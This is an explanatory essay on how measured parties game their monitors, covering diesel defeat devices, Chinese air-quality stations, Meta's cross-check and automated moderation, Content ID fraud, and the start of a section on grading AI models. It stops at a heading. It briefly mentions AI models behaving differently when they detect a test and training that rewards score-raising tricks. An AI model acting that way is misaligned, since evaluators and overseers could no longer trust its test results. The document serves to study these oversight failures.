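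National authorities had checked these settings and approved them in principle. Since 2016 manufacturers have had to declare such exceptions, which has moved some of the discretion from their software departments to the officials who decide which exceptions are justified. The ICCT's *Diesel Euro 5 and early Euro 6 cars on road emissions performance* (2023) reports that, under EU court rulings, a device that weakens the emissions controls is lawful only if it prevents an immediate risk of damage or accident, and never if it operates for most of the year in normal driving.

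The road test doesn't cover temperatures below minus 7 degrees Celsius or aggressive driving, and the European Court of Auditors warns that carmakers could design cars to perform well only within those limits. Outside checks could reveal this, but few are required. The rules that took effect in 2020 would have obliged the Netherlands to test the emissions of only about three cars a year, based on its 2016 registrations.

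Carmakers also gamed laboratory tests in the opposite direction, by overstating emissions. The EU replaced its driving cycle with a longer and more realistic one in 2017, and planned to set future carbon targets as percentage cuts from a starting point based on the new results. That gave carmakers a reason to report high emissions at first. The Commission examined 114 cars and found that the declared values were on average 4.5 percent higher than the measured values, and in one case 15 percent higher. It decided to calculate the starting point from the measured values instead.

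### What makes a test recognisable

A car can behave differently during a test only if its software can detect a difference between the test and ordinary driving. The laboratory test had many such differences, including the exact sequence of speeds and the motionless steering wheel. The road test removes most of them, but the car's sensors can still detect whether the temperature, altitude and acceleration are within the test's published limits.

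A more realistic test can work even if the software is designed to recognise it. A car may fail if its software mistakes a test for ordinary driving, so a cautious manufacturer would keep the emissions controls on whenever a test might be under way. If most ordinary driving resembles a test, the car will be clean most of the time. The manufacturer still has an incentive to cheat in conditions where the software can reliably rule out a test.

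A predictable test therefore encourages behaviour specific to the test, whether a person or a machine runs it. A bribed technician, an honest one and a fully automated laboratory would all have recorded the same low NOx figures for Volkswagen's cars. Evaluators of AI face a similar problem when a model behaves differently in response to signs that it is being tested.

Regulators can also measure cars without staging a test. Remote-sensing equipment beside the road analyses the exhaust of passing cars, so the car's software has no test procedure to detect. The equipment is less accurate than a laboratory, but usually accurate enough to identify cars far above the limit for closer examination. In 2023 the ICCT reported that recent remote-sensing campaigns had found excess NOx from diesels approved before the road test existed. By then, carmakers had recalled millions of older cars, mostly to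 update their software. The few public test results suggest that the updates did little. In nine cars that automobile clubs tested on a motorway cycle, the updates cut NOx by an average of only 25 percent.

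## Air pollution monitors in Chinese cities

Unlike Volkswagen, which didn't control the instruments that tested its cars, Chinese city governments once ran the air monitors their superiors used to judge them. Since 2005 the central government has evaluated city leaders partly on environmental targets, and a good evaluation helps them win promotion. Cleaning the air can mean restraining the factories that support the local economy, so leaders have had a reason to lower the readings instead. The central government responded by automating the readings between late 2012 and the start of 2015 and hiring outside firms to run the monitoring stations from 2016.

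### When cities reported their own air

City environmental bureaus used to collect readings from their stations and send them to the central government, which did not validate them. A bureau could leave out the worst hours and days, or report a lower number. The rules made omissions easy because a monthly average needed data from only five days.

In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing began publishing its own hourly readings of fine particles, and four consulates later did the same. Their figures were typically higher than the official ones, and people began to doubt the official data. Economists also found irregularities around an index value of 100, a critical threshold in the official system, but they could not tell from these how much pollution cities hid on other days.

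### The jump on the day of automation

Automated stations sent their readings to the central government in real time, and the public could see them every hour. The system raised an alert when neighbouring stations disagreed. The first 74 cities had to switch to automated stations by 1 January 2013, and another 116 by 1 January 2014. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) used these dates to estimate how much pollution the cities had been hiding. It covered 654 stations in 123 cities that had data from both before and after the switch.

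Their method, a regression discontinuity design, looks for a sudden jump at a known date. Pollution varies from day to day, but it has no reason to leap on the day a city changes how it reports. The researchers adjusted the readings for the station, the month and the weather, and then in essence fitted

P = a + Jd + b₁t + b₂td + e

where P is the adjusted reading, t is the number of days since automation (negative before it), and d is 1 after automation and 0 before. The terms b₁ and b₂ allow for different trends on either side of the date, and e is the remaining variation. J is the jump at t = 0. The main estimate used the 263 days on each side, with the most weight on the days closest to the switch.

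The jump in PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) was about 35 micrograms per cubic metre. That is 35 percent of the average reading after automation, so the manual reports had left out roughly a third of the pollution.

This interpretation requires that nothing else changed on the same day. Cities kept the same equipment for PM10, and neither the weather nor satellite measurements of haze jumped. Cities could have timed the switch to disguise past cheating, but the jump was even larger, at 57 micrograms, in the 84 cities that switched exactly on the deadline. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 percent, and sulphur dioxide did not change significantly. Cities had less reason to underreport these gases, because PM10 determined the official index more than 90 percent of the time.

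Of the 74 cities with complete data, 33 had a statistically significant jump in reported pollution after automation, and in 12 the estimated jump exceeded 75 micrograms. One station in Zhuzhou had reported about 11 micrograms with little variation, but its readings were several times higher after automation. A station in Beijing showed hardly any change. Poorer and more polluted cities under-reported more, but under-reporting had no clear relationship with a city's record of corruption convictions. One would expect this pattern if officials were protecting their careers rather than taking bribes.

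To see whether the increase lasted, Greenstone and colleagues compared stations in cities that automated on 1 January 2013 with the nearest stations in cities that automated a year later. Reported PM10 was 24 to 32 percent higher in the cities that automated first over the following year. The estimate for the last six months is less precise and, in some versions, not statistically significant. They also trained a neural network on the later data to predict PM10 from satellite haze and weather, and applied it to the years before automation. Its predictions averaged 24 micrograms above what cities had reported, a large gap but smaller than the jump after automation.

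### Wet air and blocked samplers

Officials could no longer edit the readings, but their bureaus still ran the stations and could change the air that reached the sensors. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) cites environment ministry reports that describe spraying water near sensors as a common tactic. Moisture makes particles settle, which lowers the reading. The paper reproduces a photograph of a mobile cannon spraying mist above a station. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. They sometimes took it out when the readings became implausibly low and put it back when pollution rose.

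It is unclear how much such tampering lowered readings nationally. Greenstone and colleagues suspect that the press covered spraying more than its frequency warranted. The tampering can't have reversed most of the gain from automation in the first months, because reported PM10 remained much higher than before.

The government later used more technology to try to prevent tampering. According to China Daily (2020), a state newspaper, each of 1,436 national stations had four AI cameras, two around the sampling equipment and two in the control room. The newspaper said the monitoring system made falsification almost impossible and had helped police uncover a case in the city of Linfen. Cameras may deter intruders but are less useful against an operator who is authorized to be there.

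Automated monitors also led cities to do more about pollution. Axbard and Deng (2024), in *Informed Enforcement*, studied cities that received new monitors in 2015 and found that officials penalised more polluters and that pollution fell. La Nauze and Tan (2024), in *A Comment on "Informed Enforcement"*, reproduced the main claims. For factories within 10 kilometres of a monitor, the chance of a penalty rose by 0.33 percentage points, compared with an average of 0.46 percent.

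Some of this effort went to the areas around the sensors. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, found that pollution next to automated monitors fell by 3.2 percent relative to areas farther away. People near the monitors breathed cleaner air, but the readings overstated air quality in the rest of the city.

### Six outside firms

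After press reports of tampering, the environment ministry took the stations away from the cities. It didn't have enough staff to run nearly 1,500 stations itself, so in December 2015 it awarded six private firms contracts to run them from 2016 to 2018. The cities had handed over almost all the stations by October 2016.

To keep the firms from becoming close to local officials, the ministry paid the operating costs itself and gave each firm two groups of cities, usually scattered across several provinces. No firm ran stations in its home city. This arrangement resembled the outside draw at Madagascar's customs.

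The data seem to have improved at first. Axbard and Deng (2020), an earlier version of the *Informed Enforcement* paper, reports that station readings followed satellite haze about 40 percent more closely after the firms took over. All the stations changed hands at the same time, so something else could have caused the improvement. But "background" stations, whose readings don't count in officials' evaluations, showed no significant improvement, although that estimate is imprecise. Niu and Gao (2024), in *Does the market tell the truth?*, also found that environmental data became more accurate after outside organisations got involved.

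However, the ministry didn't stop firms that ran a city's official stations from also selling to that city. Cities do their own pollution monitoring as well, mostly in outlying districts and industrial zones, and they buy equipment and services for it from private companies.

### Contracts for the city's own monitor

Fisman and colleagues collected 431 contracts that the six firms won from local environmental bureaus between 2015 and 2018. For each city, they compared the firm that ran its stations with the other five, before and after the reform. As an invented example, suppose cities signed contracts with their own operators in 10 percent of quarters before the reform and 24 percent afterwards, while the figure for the other firms fell from 13 to 11 percent. The estimated effect would be the 14-point rise plus the 2-point fall, or 16 percentage points. Changes that affected all six firms,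 such as a larger monitoring budget, would cancel out.

The real estimate was 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 percent per quarter in 2015. Both numbers cover only pairs of cities and firms that signed at least one contract during the four years. Among all possible pairs, the chance rose by 1.2 points from a base of 0.9 percent. The chance more than doubled by both measures, but these contracts remained rare. Of the 291 cities with economic data, 34 signed one with their own operator.

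A city might hire its operator for innocent reasons, such as knowing the firm's work or wanting compatible equipment, but two findings make these explanations less likely, though they don't exclude them. Fisman and colleagues argue that familiarity should build up gradually, whereas the contracts increased sharply as soon as the reform began. They also obtained the equipment list from one operator's agreement with the ministry, and none of the six firms made anything on it.

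Stronger evidence comes from comparing cities by the age of their Communist Party secretary, the top local decision-maker. Officials at this level normally retire at 60 and must be able to serve three years in a new post. Promotions cluster around the National People's Congress, which met in March 2018, so a secretary older than 57 then had little chance of promotion. In cities with older secretaries, contracts with the operator rose by a statistically insignificant 3.5 points. The increase was 21.8 points larger where the secretary was 57 or younger.

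This comparison leaves out Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and Chongqing, where party secretaries retire at 65. The exclusion is reasonable, but the evidence that only leaders who could still be promoted sought these contracts depends on it. When the four cities are included, the increase under older secretaries is 11 points and statistically significant.

### Readings fell while satellite estimates did not

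Fisman and colleagues then examined how pollution changed after a city first hired its own operator. They compared the city's stations with those in other cities and adjusted for weather, for changes common to the province or the operator, and for the city's own trend. The table shows their estimates converted to percentages. PM2.5 means fine particles up to 2.5 micrometres across.

| Measure | Change after the first contract | Margin of error (95%) |
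|---|---|---|
| PM2.5 reported by stations | −5.4% | about 3.5 points |
| PM10 reported by stations | −4.1% | about 3.3 points |
| PM2.5, main satellite estimate | +0.1% | about 3.1 points |
| PM2.5, second satellite estimate | −0.9% | about 2.2 points |

The readings had not been declining before the contract, but they fell soon after it and stayed lower. A stricter test compared cities that hired the operator of their own official stations with cities that signed a contract in the same month with another of the six firms. Reported PM2.5 fell by about 8 percent in the first group relative to the second, which suggests that the drop depended on hiring the firm that ran the official stations.

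The main satellite estimate agrees only loosely with ground readings, which weakens the comparison. When it is 10 percent higher, the ground reading is about 3 percent higher on average. It relies partly on atmospheric models and covers a circle of 10 kilometres around each station, so it could miss a real improvement close to the ground. The second satellite estimate follows ground readings much more closely, partly because it is calibrated against ground measurements. Any falsely low ground readings should therefore have lowered this estimate too. It did not fall significantly either, so a real improvement of 5 percent is unlikely.

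Nobody has shown how the readings were lowered. The stations ran automatically, so Fisman and colleagues think somebody more likely altered the air than the data. Rain normally washes particles out of the air, but after a city hired the operator of its stations, rain no longer lowered reported PM2.5 and lowered reported PM10 by less than before. That could happen if somebody was already wetting the air on dry days. City workers could have done the spraying, with the operator keeping quiet in return for the contract. The researchers infer this unspoken exchange from the patterns in the readings and have no direct evidence of an agreement.

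### Fewer penalties near the stations

A city that can lower its readings has less need to confront large polluters. Fisman and colleagues compared factories within 15 kilometres of a station with factories in the same city 30 to 45 kilometres away, too far to affect the readings much. After a city hired its operator, the chance of an air pollution penalty in a given quarter fell by 2.7 percentage points for nearby factories relative to distant ones. The average chance had been 2.9 percent. Penalties for water, noise and other pollution did not change in this way.

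Part of that difference arose because officials penalised distant factories more often. In a version of the analysis that can separate the two groups, the chance of a penalty rose by 1.3 points for distant factories and fell by 0.9 points, nearly a third of the average rate, for nearby ones. Factories near stations had about twice the assets of distant ones, so cities seem to have moved enforcement from larger polluters to smaller ones. After automation, by contrast, officials had penalised factories near the monitors more often.

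### The estimate that 65 to 130 percent was undone

Fisman and colleagues offer a rough calculation of the harm to air quality. They compared satellite estimates of PM2.5 in the last quarters of 2015 and 2018, among the more polluted half of cities. Pollution fell by 0.56 micrograms less in cities that had hired their own operator than in those that had not. They divided this by 0.42 to 0.86 micrograms, the improvement that they attribute to the monitoring programme on the basis of Axbard and Deng's published paper:

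0.56 / 0.86 = 65%

0.56 / 0.42 = 133%

They conclude that collusion undid 65 to 130 percent of the reform's improvement in the cities concerned. A figure above 100 percent would mean that the air in those cities was dirtier than it would have been without the reform.

The 0.56 micrograms come from the period when outside firms ran the stations, but the divisor measures the effect of a different reform, the real-time monitors that cities received in 2015. The calculation therefore doesn't give the share of the gain from outsourcing that was lost.

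The divisor may also be too small. The 2020 version of Axbard and Deng's paper gives a similar range, 0.41 to 0.64 micrograms, as the effect of each additional monitor, and the median city in that study had three. If the published range is also per monitor, pollution in a city with three would have fallen by 1.26 to 2.58 micrograms, and the contracts would have undone only 22 to 44 percent of that improvement. The 2020 range also depends on the loose link between satellite haze and ground readings, which Axbard and Deng used to convert haze into micrograms.

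The estimate of 0.56 micrograms is also uncertain. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.0, which alone would put the result anywhere between 13 and 240 percent. There was no detectable effect in the less polluted half of cities. Cities also chose whether to hire their operators, and those that did were already larger and more polluted, so other differences could explain why their air improved less. The calculation supports the idea that the contracts did real harm, but the percentage is little more than a guess.

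### Outside checks on smokestacks

Factory smokestacks have their own monitors, which the polluters usually control. According to Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, major polluters must install and maintain the equipment, or hire someone to do it, and connect it to the ministry's online platform. A factory can use this control to produce falsely favourable readings.

The government has added a data quality control system with outside auditing to these monitors. Researchers who studied its introduction found that it significantly restricted manipulation and made the data more authentic. This is consistent with the early improvement at the city stations after the outside firms arrived. Whether the benefit lasts may depend on what else the auditors can sell to the factories they check.

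### How much accuracy was lost again

Researchers measured how reported PM10 changed both when readings were automated and when cities hired the station operators, so the two effects can be roughly compared. About 35 percent of the PM10 level that stations reported after automation had previously gone unreported. The cities' contracts with operators then lowered reported PM10 by about 4 percent. By the same calculation as in the restaurant example, cities that hired their own operators lost about 12 percent of the gain in accuracy.

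That figure combines two studies of different groups of cities. The cities that hired their operators were unusually polluted and may have hidden more pollution before automation, which would make the share smaller. Tampering that involved no contract would make the share larger. The cities with contracts had about 13 percent of the station readings, so the contracts would have lowered reported PM2.5 across the country by less than 1 percent. Most of automation's gain in accuracy therefore seems to have lasted, at least until 2018.

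The loss in actual air quality could be proportionally much greater, since even a small reduction in the readings may let officials avoid penalising a large factory. Fisman and colleagues suggest that the ministry could have barred operators from selling to the cities they monitored, but warn that this might have discouraged firms from bidding to run the stations.

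## Content moderation by staff, classifiers and matching databases

China's environment ministry could take control of the air monitors from the cities it was judging. Social media platforms have no such separation, because the same company writes the rules, runs the software that enforces them and earns money from the users and advertisers it polices. It may lose an advertiser by removing a post mistakenly, or gain viewers by leaving up a popular post that breaks the rules. Much of the public evidence concerns Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and funds an outside body, the Oversight Board, to review some of its decisions. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts but can decline its broader recommendations.

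### How a platform judges a post

When someone posts on Facebook or Instagram, a machine-learned classifier estimates whether the post breaks a rule, and a matching database checks whether it copies something reviewers have already judged. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* explains that software decides the clear cases and sends others to human reviewers, prioritising severe or fast-spreading posts. Users can also report posts, and most people whose posts Meta removes can appeal to the company and then to the Oversight Board. Specialised staff apply rules that require context and can overrule the software and the ordinary reviewers. They can also excuse a violation because a post is newsworthy or breaks the letter of a rule but not its spirit. Senior managers occasionally decide the hardest cases.

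According to the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, published in December 2022, Meta was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its rules. Even at 99 percent accuracy, it would have made a million mistakes a day. Only about 0.01 percent of the content it flagged reached staff who could apply the contextual rules and exceptions. The board itself can hear only a tiny fraction of complaints. Users submitted 193,137 cases in the fourth quarter of 2022, and the board published five case decisions in that period, according to its *Q4 2022 transparency report*.

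A platform with too few reviewers can also close reports automatically before anyone reviews them. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes an Instagram user who reported an AI-generated image of an Indian woman as pornography. Meta's system closed the report after 48 hours without anyone looking at it, then closed the user's appeal in the same way. Meta removed the image only after the Oversight Board took up the case.

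### Extra review for selected accounts

Since 2013 Meta has run a programme, now called cross-check, that protects selected accounts from mistaken removals. Meta removes most people's posts as soon as it finds a violation, but it leaves a post from a listed account up until other staff have reviewed it. In October 2021 the lists contained about 660,000 accounts, including those of politicians, journalists and dissidents, as well as "advertisers of high value", whom Meta listed partly to protect its revenue. Until September 2020 most Meta employees could add an account.

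Facebook's cross-check programme became a public controversy in 2021, when the Wall Street Journal published documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* quotes a 2019 internal review, which found widespread favouritism that was "not publicly defensible". Meta then asked the Oversight Board for advice. Meta answered 58 of the board's 74 questions fully and 11 partially, and did not answer the other five.

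The board concluded that cross-check was designed more to satisfy business concerns than to protect human rights. When Meta chose accounts for the program, it considered how much they spent on advertising and how senior a manager would have to deal with a moderation mistake. Account owners could therefore get protection without offering a bribe or even asking, because staff acted on the trouble they expected those owners to cause.

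By 2022 Meta had added a second route into cross-check, in which an algorithm ranked flagged posts from all users by factors such as their likely audience and the chance that the first decision was wrong. But reviewers had to review posts from the listed accounts first.

| | Post from a listed account | Post chosen by the algorithm | Any other flagged post |
|---|---|---|---|
| While awaiting review | Stays up | Stays up | Meta acts at once |
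| Extra human review | Guaranteed, up to four more rounds | Only if reviewers have time | None through cross-check |
| If nobody reviews it | Stays up | Meta acts after two to four days | |

Decisions on listed accounts took more than five days on average, and about 12 days for accounts in the United States. One decision took 222 days. Meta acknowledged that posts get most of their views when they are new, so a removal after several days prevents little harm. A Brazilian football star posted a video showing intimate images of another person without consent. It reached 56 million views on Facebook and Instagram before Meta removed it more than a day later, a delay Meta blamed on a backlog.

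Meta justified the extra review by its overturn rate, the share of flagged posts that later reviewers found acceptable. For listed accounts, this rate varied between 30 and 90 percent over about a year, and for posts chosen by the algorithm it was 70 to 80 percent. If the later reviewers were right, cross-check prevented many mistakes, but Meta also wrongly removed many of the posts the algorithm had chosen when reviewers ran out of time to check them.

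Lenient reviewers would produce a high overturn rate in Meta's cross-check program, just as accurate ones would. Meta could have distinguished the two by having other reviewers judge a sample of the same posts without knowing who wrote them. It gave the Oversight Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check was more accurate than its ordinary procedures.

Meta's "technical corrections" automatically exempted particular accounts from enforcement of particular rules, without a reviewer, and overrode almost any decision by software or staff. Meta applied about a thousand a day but didn't tell the board how many accounts benefited. It has described innocent uses, such as protecting reputable publishers whose frequent posting sets off the spam filter.

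Extra review can also be legitimate, because a mistake about a widely followed account affects more people, and because governments or organised groups may try to silence dissidents with false reports. The stronger objection, which Riley (2022) made in a submission to the board, is that cross-check lets Meta automate enforcement as widely as possible and then reverse by hand the removals that would hurt its business. Automation took away most reviewers' discretion over ordinary users' posts, while the company kept discretion over the accounts it cared about most.

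### What Meta changed and what it refused

Of the Oversight Board's 32 numbered recommendations, Meta agreed to carry out 11 in full and 15 in part, rejected five, and said it would study one. It agreed to clear the backlog, to continue removing the most severe violations before the extra review, and to separate accounts listed for business reasons from the rest where possible. The board later reported that Meta had cleared the outstanding backlogs and cut its list of enforcement exemptions by more than half.

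Meta refused to mark listed accounts publicly, even those of politicians and business partners, saying this would attract attackers and encourage gaming. It also refused to publish how many views a post received during extra review if reviewers later found that it broke the rules. That figure would have given outsiders a direct measure of the harm from the delay.

Commercial influence on the lists also remained. In its reply to the board, Meta said its legal and partnerships teams decided who qualified for three of the six categories of listed accounts. It also said that repeated violations alone did not justify removing an account from the lists, partly because a mistake might be especially harmful to the company.

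According to Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, the staff in charge of cross-check asked the board in March 2025 how to extend the programme to more users. Meta then invested more in a system that sends a post to several reviewers and follows the majority. Its most specialised reviewers continued to handle sensitive material such as journalism and activism.

### A request from the London police

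Governments can put pressure on the same specialised staff. In a case the Oversight Board decided in late 2022, London police had asked Instagram to remove a drill rap track. According to Androbreak, the track's video referred to a 2017 shooting, and the concern was that it could lead to gang retaliation. Instagram manually removed 52 posts containing the track, and its automated systems removed it another 112 times.

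The musician appealed, and a reviewer outside the specialised team restored the track. A week later, after another police request, Meta overruled that reviewer and removed the track again. The board found the removals wrong and questioned whether Meta had assessed the police's request independently. *Instagram should have rejected police pressure to ban rap song* (Robertson, 2022) quotes the board's warning that platforms should not remove everything the police want removed.

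The decision changed twice in the direction the police wanted, and a reviewer outside the team handling the request saw no violation. The police may have known something about local gangs that the reviewer didn't, and nobody has suggested that they paid or threatened anyone. The automated systems more than tripled the number of removals without anyone having to ask again.

### One wrong entry, enforced on every copy

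A matching database converts an image into a string of data, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of images that reviewers have already judged. Meta calls these databases banks and keeps separate ones for different rules. It configures each bank to respond to a match by deleting the post, covering it with a warning or exempting it because reviewers have approved the image. Meta can check new posts as people upload them or search old ones.

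The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes how a wrong database entry led to a post's removal. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of three police officers beating someone. A reviewer later added the image by mistake to a matching database for content related to criminal organisations. In January 2022 the software found the 16-month-old post, which had three views, and removed it. The user appealed, but Meta upheld the removal under a different rule.

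The software had also removed other users' copies of the cartoon. Those users filed 215 appeals and won 210, or 98 percent. Each successful appeal restored a post, but the cartoon stayed in the bank and the software could go on removing other copies. The appeals set off an automatic alert to Meta's engineers, but nobody had removed the entry a month later, when the Oversight Board raised the case. Meta then restored all the remaining posts and cancelled the penalties on the users' accounts.

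The total number of removals was probably much higher than 215, since many people don't appeal. If, hypothetically, one affected user in 20 had appealed, there would have been 4,300 removals. Meta calculated the total but barred the board from publishing it, arguing that it did not accurately reflect the quality of the system.

Nothing in the case suggests that the reviewer was biased or corrupt. But someone who wanted to suppress criticism of the police would only need to get one image into the bank, rather than influence the decision on every post. To prevent false entries, Meta requires two reviewers to agree before an image enters this kind of bank. This requirement makes corruption harder but did not prevent the mistake.

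A false entry could also spread beyond one company. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2022) noted that Meta takes part in a shared industry database of terrorist content and that it was unclear how Meta kept that database separate from its own banks. In response to the cartoon case, Meta wrote in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that it was developing ways to flag doubtful entries for another review. It was also testing a "hygiene sweep" that would use patterns in appeals to find the source of repeated mistakes.

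### Claiming other people's songs

YouTube's Content ID system lets copyright owners submit reference files of their songs or films and compares users' uploads with them. When the software finds a match, the claimant can block the video or leave it up and collect the advertising revenue. The software can recognise a song, but it relies on the claimant's word about who owns it.

YouTube restricts access to Content ID. According to its report on the second half of 2022, over 9,000 partners could use the system, and they had to show a need for it, an understanding of copyright and the resources to manage it. YouTube acknowledged in an earlier report that careless use could harm other copyright owners and lawful expression.

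Two men in the United States, Webster Batista and Jose Teran, got around these restrictions. According to the US Department of Justice, their company, MediaMuv, falsely claimed to own more than 50,000 song titles and collected about $23.4 million in royalties.

TechSpot reports that MediaMuv, which was not a direct member of Content ID, gained access through another company that YouTube trusted. It also reports that MediaMuv at one point had five to eight workers, who used specialist software to find songs nobody was collecting money for.

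The software matched the songs correctly, so a more accurate version would only have found more videos for MediaMuv to claim. Users who had put someone else's song in a video had little reason to dispute the claim, since they didn't own the song either. The average title brought in less than $470, which gave most individual artists little incentive to investigate. Teran received a 70-month sentence. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution* reports that both men went to prison and that hundreds of artists came forward after the prosecution. The restitution was about a seventh of what the two had taken.

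Van der Sar (2026), in *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, reports that claims continued to rise, by 14 percent in a year, while the number of copyright owners with access to Content ID fell. Uploaders still rarely dispute claims, but when they do, they win more often than they lose. Software made over 99 percent of the claims in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*.

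People are more likely to dispute a claim when they have a good case, so the uploaders' success rate can't be applied to all claims. Some users may not understand the process or may fear a penalty, so a claim that goes undisputed isn't necessarily right. At this scale, even a low error rate produces many unfounded claims. For example, using invented rates, if uploaders disputed one claim in 200 and won 60 percent of the time, YouTube would have had 7.5 million unfounded claims in 2025 among the disputed ones alone.

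### Less automated searching, more automated judgement

In January 2025 Meta said it would cut back automated moderation, continuing to use software to search for illegal content and severe violations but generally waiting for a user's report before acting on less serious ones. It said the change would allow more speech and reduce mistakes. Critics saw an attempt to please Donald Trump, who had long accused the company of censorship and was about to return to the presidency. The timing fits that explanation, but Meta's high overturn rates show that it also had a problem with mistaken removals.

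Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave worldwide accuracy figures for the first time. More than 90 percent of removals on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram were correct. Meta also reported that the share of views going to harmful content had stayed about the same in most categories, but had risen for nudity and graphic violence on both platforms and for bullying on Facebook.

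Meta attributed these increases largely to changes in reviewer training and procedures, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples it uses for measurement. If that is right, the published figures can change when the company instructs its reviewers differently, so they are not an independent measure of what is on the platform.

Meta has also been automating checks on its own products. Before Meta launches a feature, risk reviewers consider whether it could violate privacy, harm children or help harmful content spread. In May 2025 NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of these reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an immediate decision. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new or complex problems. However, the team that wants to launch the product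 supplies the answers, so it could game the review by describing a risky feature as routine.

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would introduce more advanced AI over the next few years to enforce its rules (Meta, 2026). By June, large language models had taken over about half of the requests that human reviewers used to handle, according to a Financial Times report. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, attributes that figure to Meta. The 90 percent in the headline is misleading because the planned reduction of more than 90 percent by the end of the year applied only to specific types of content (The News International, *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI*, 2026).

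凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, adds that the change could save Meta billions of dollars a year and that people still usually handled appeals. RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026) says that Meta first used Google's Gemini and then switched to its own model, which it trained on human moderators' decisions. A model trained this way can learn the moderators' mistakes along with their expertise. As Meta employs fewer moderators, it will have fewer new human decisions for correcting the model.

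### The case for automation and the critics' reply

There are arguments besides cost for replacing reviewers with software. Software can act before a harmful post has spread, and a single model can apply a rule more uniformly than thousands of people working for different contractors. It can also spare people from looking at violence and abuse all day. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the journalist Charles Arthur, who observes that critics object both to traumatising human moderators and to replacing them with AI. Heer thinks both methods have serious problems, but blames Meta for building platforms too large to manage.

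Meta says the new systems are also more accurate. Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes Meta's claim that in recent tests they made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10 percent more violations. According to Vanguard, a Nigerian newspaper, Meta reported 60 percent fewer errors in detecting adult sexual solicitation and promised to keep people in a key role in high-risk decisions.

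If human reviewers were wrong in 10 of every 100 decisions, a 13 percent reduction in errors would leave about 8.7. That is worthwhile across millions of posts, but the average doesn't show who suffers from the remaining errors. It can improve while results get worse for a political minority or speakers of a small language, particularly since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

Meta employees who spoke anonymously to the Guardian in November 2026 said that Meta's moderation AI struggled with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and often removed acceptable posts. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026) reports one employee's warning that faster systems can also make mistakes on a larger scale. Some moderation teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, and others had disappeared. These accounts come from people whose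 colleagues had lost their jobs, and they don't include an error rate to compare with Meta's. Meta also has a stake in the result, and it designed and ran its own tests.

One employee complained that even people who know someone at Meta now have trouble finding anyone who can help. Having fewer employees who can intervene could reduce favouritism, because personal contacts matter less. It also makes honest mistakes harder to correct, and the benefit would disappear if the remaining staff dealt mainly with important accounts. In October 2026 the monitoring group CyberWell told the Oversight Board in a submission, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, that platforms still enforced their rules inconsistently against accounts with large audiences that repeatedly spread hateful content.

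### What European disclosures let outsiders check

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish moderation reports twice a year. For each official EU language, the reports must give the number of moderators and indicators of how accurate the platform's automated systems are. Outsiders can use these figures to check whether a platform has cut its staff for a language and whether its reported accuracy has changed. The accuracy figures still come from the platform. The act also requires an annual independent audit, but the platform pays for it.

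When a platform restricts a post, it generally has to tell the user why and send that explanation to a public database. Each entry records whether software found the post and whether software made the decision. Researchers can therefore track how much enforcement each platform has automated and which rules it cites. The database does not include the post itself, so researchers can't use it to tell whether a decision was right.

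The database also covers only restrictions. If a platform leaves up an advertiser's post that it would have removed from an ordinary account, the database has no record of this cross-check kind of favouritism. Separately, the act lets approved researchers request internal data to study serious risks to the public. With access to cross-check records, they could compare how Meta treated similar posts from listed and unlisted accounts, and how many people saw each post before it came down.

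## AI models graded by people and by other models

AI developers use human raters and models similar to Meta's moderation software to judge what their own systems write. Some of the scores are used to rank finished models, which helps customers and investors decide whose models to pay for. Others are used in training, where a program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This process reinforces whatever raises the score, including tricks that only make an answer look better, so gaming can happen during training without anyone intending it.

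### How votes become a score

The best-known system of human grading is Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023 and since renamed Arena. A visitor types a question, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Simply averaging each model's wins would reward models that happened to face weak opponents. As Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain, the site instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates every model's strength at once from the record of who beat whom. On the site's scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

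P = 1/(1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

where a and b are the two models' scores. Ties aside, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 percent of the votes between them.

Capturing these graders would be difficult because there are a great many of them, they have no career at stake, and they don't know whose answer they are reading. But a developer could still influence which results the public saw. Before releasing a model, it could enter several versions under false names, look at their scores and publish only the one it preferred. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in March 2025, just before the company released Llama 4, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had 10 private versions in the first three months of that year, and academic laboratories had none.

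### The best of 27

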